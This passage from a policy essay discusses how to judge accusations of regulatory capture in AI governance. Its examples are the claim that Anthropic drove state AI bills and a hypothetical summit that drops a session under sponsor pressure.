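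Finally, accusers should say what evidence would make them withdraw the charge. Sacks called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation. R Street counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills introduced in state legislatures in a year, so one company is unlikely to be behind most of them. Sacks could offer to withdraw the claim if legislators had drafted the main bills before Anthropic contacted them, or if Anthropic had supported rules that cost it more than its smaller rivals. If no evidence would change an accuser's mind, others have little reason to treat the charge as a finding.

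### When capture hides behind honest disagreement

People can also mistake real capture for principled disagreement. Almost any AI priority has some thoughtful supporters, so a body that has given in to a sponsor can usually find respectable reasons for what it did. It can then accuse its critics of being unable to accept that reasonable people disagree.

Checks on motives won't always catch capture, because a rich partner can pay for sincere people who already agree with it to take part. An accuser who looks for independent supporters of the new agenda will find them, and they will give their reasons honestly. The accuser needs to examine invitations, grants and drafts to learn why these people took part and others didn't.

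A body's leaders may also believe in a change that they made under pressure. Suppose a summit host doubts that AI could escape human control, and drops a session on the subject because a sponsor threatens to withdraw otherwise. The host's doubts are real, but the host might still have held the session without the threat. If the host had the same doubts a year earlier and held the session anyway, the threat is the better explanation for dropping it.

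Officials could also misuse Yackee's findings to dismiss every complaint as self-interested because it comes from the losing side. If a union says that a summit cut its proposal after a sponsor objected, the organisers should publish the drafts and the sponsor's comments, even if the union would have complained anyway.
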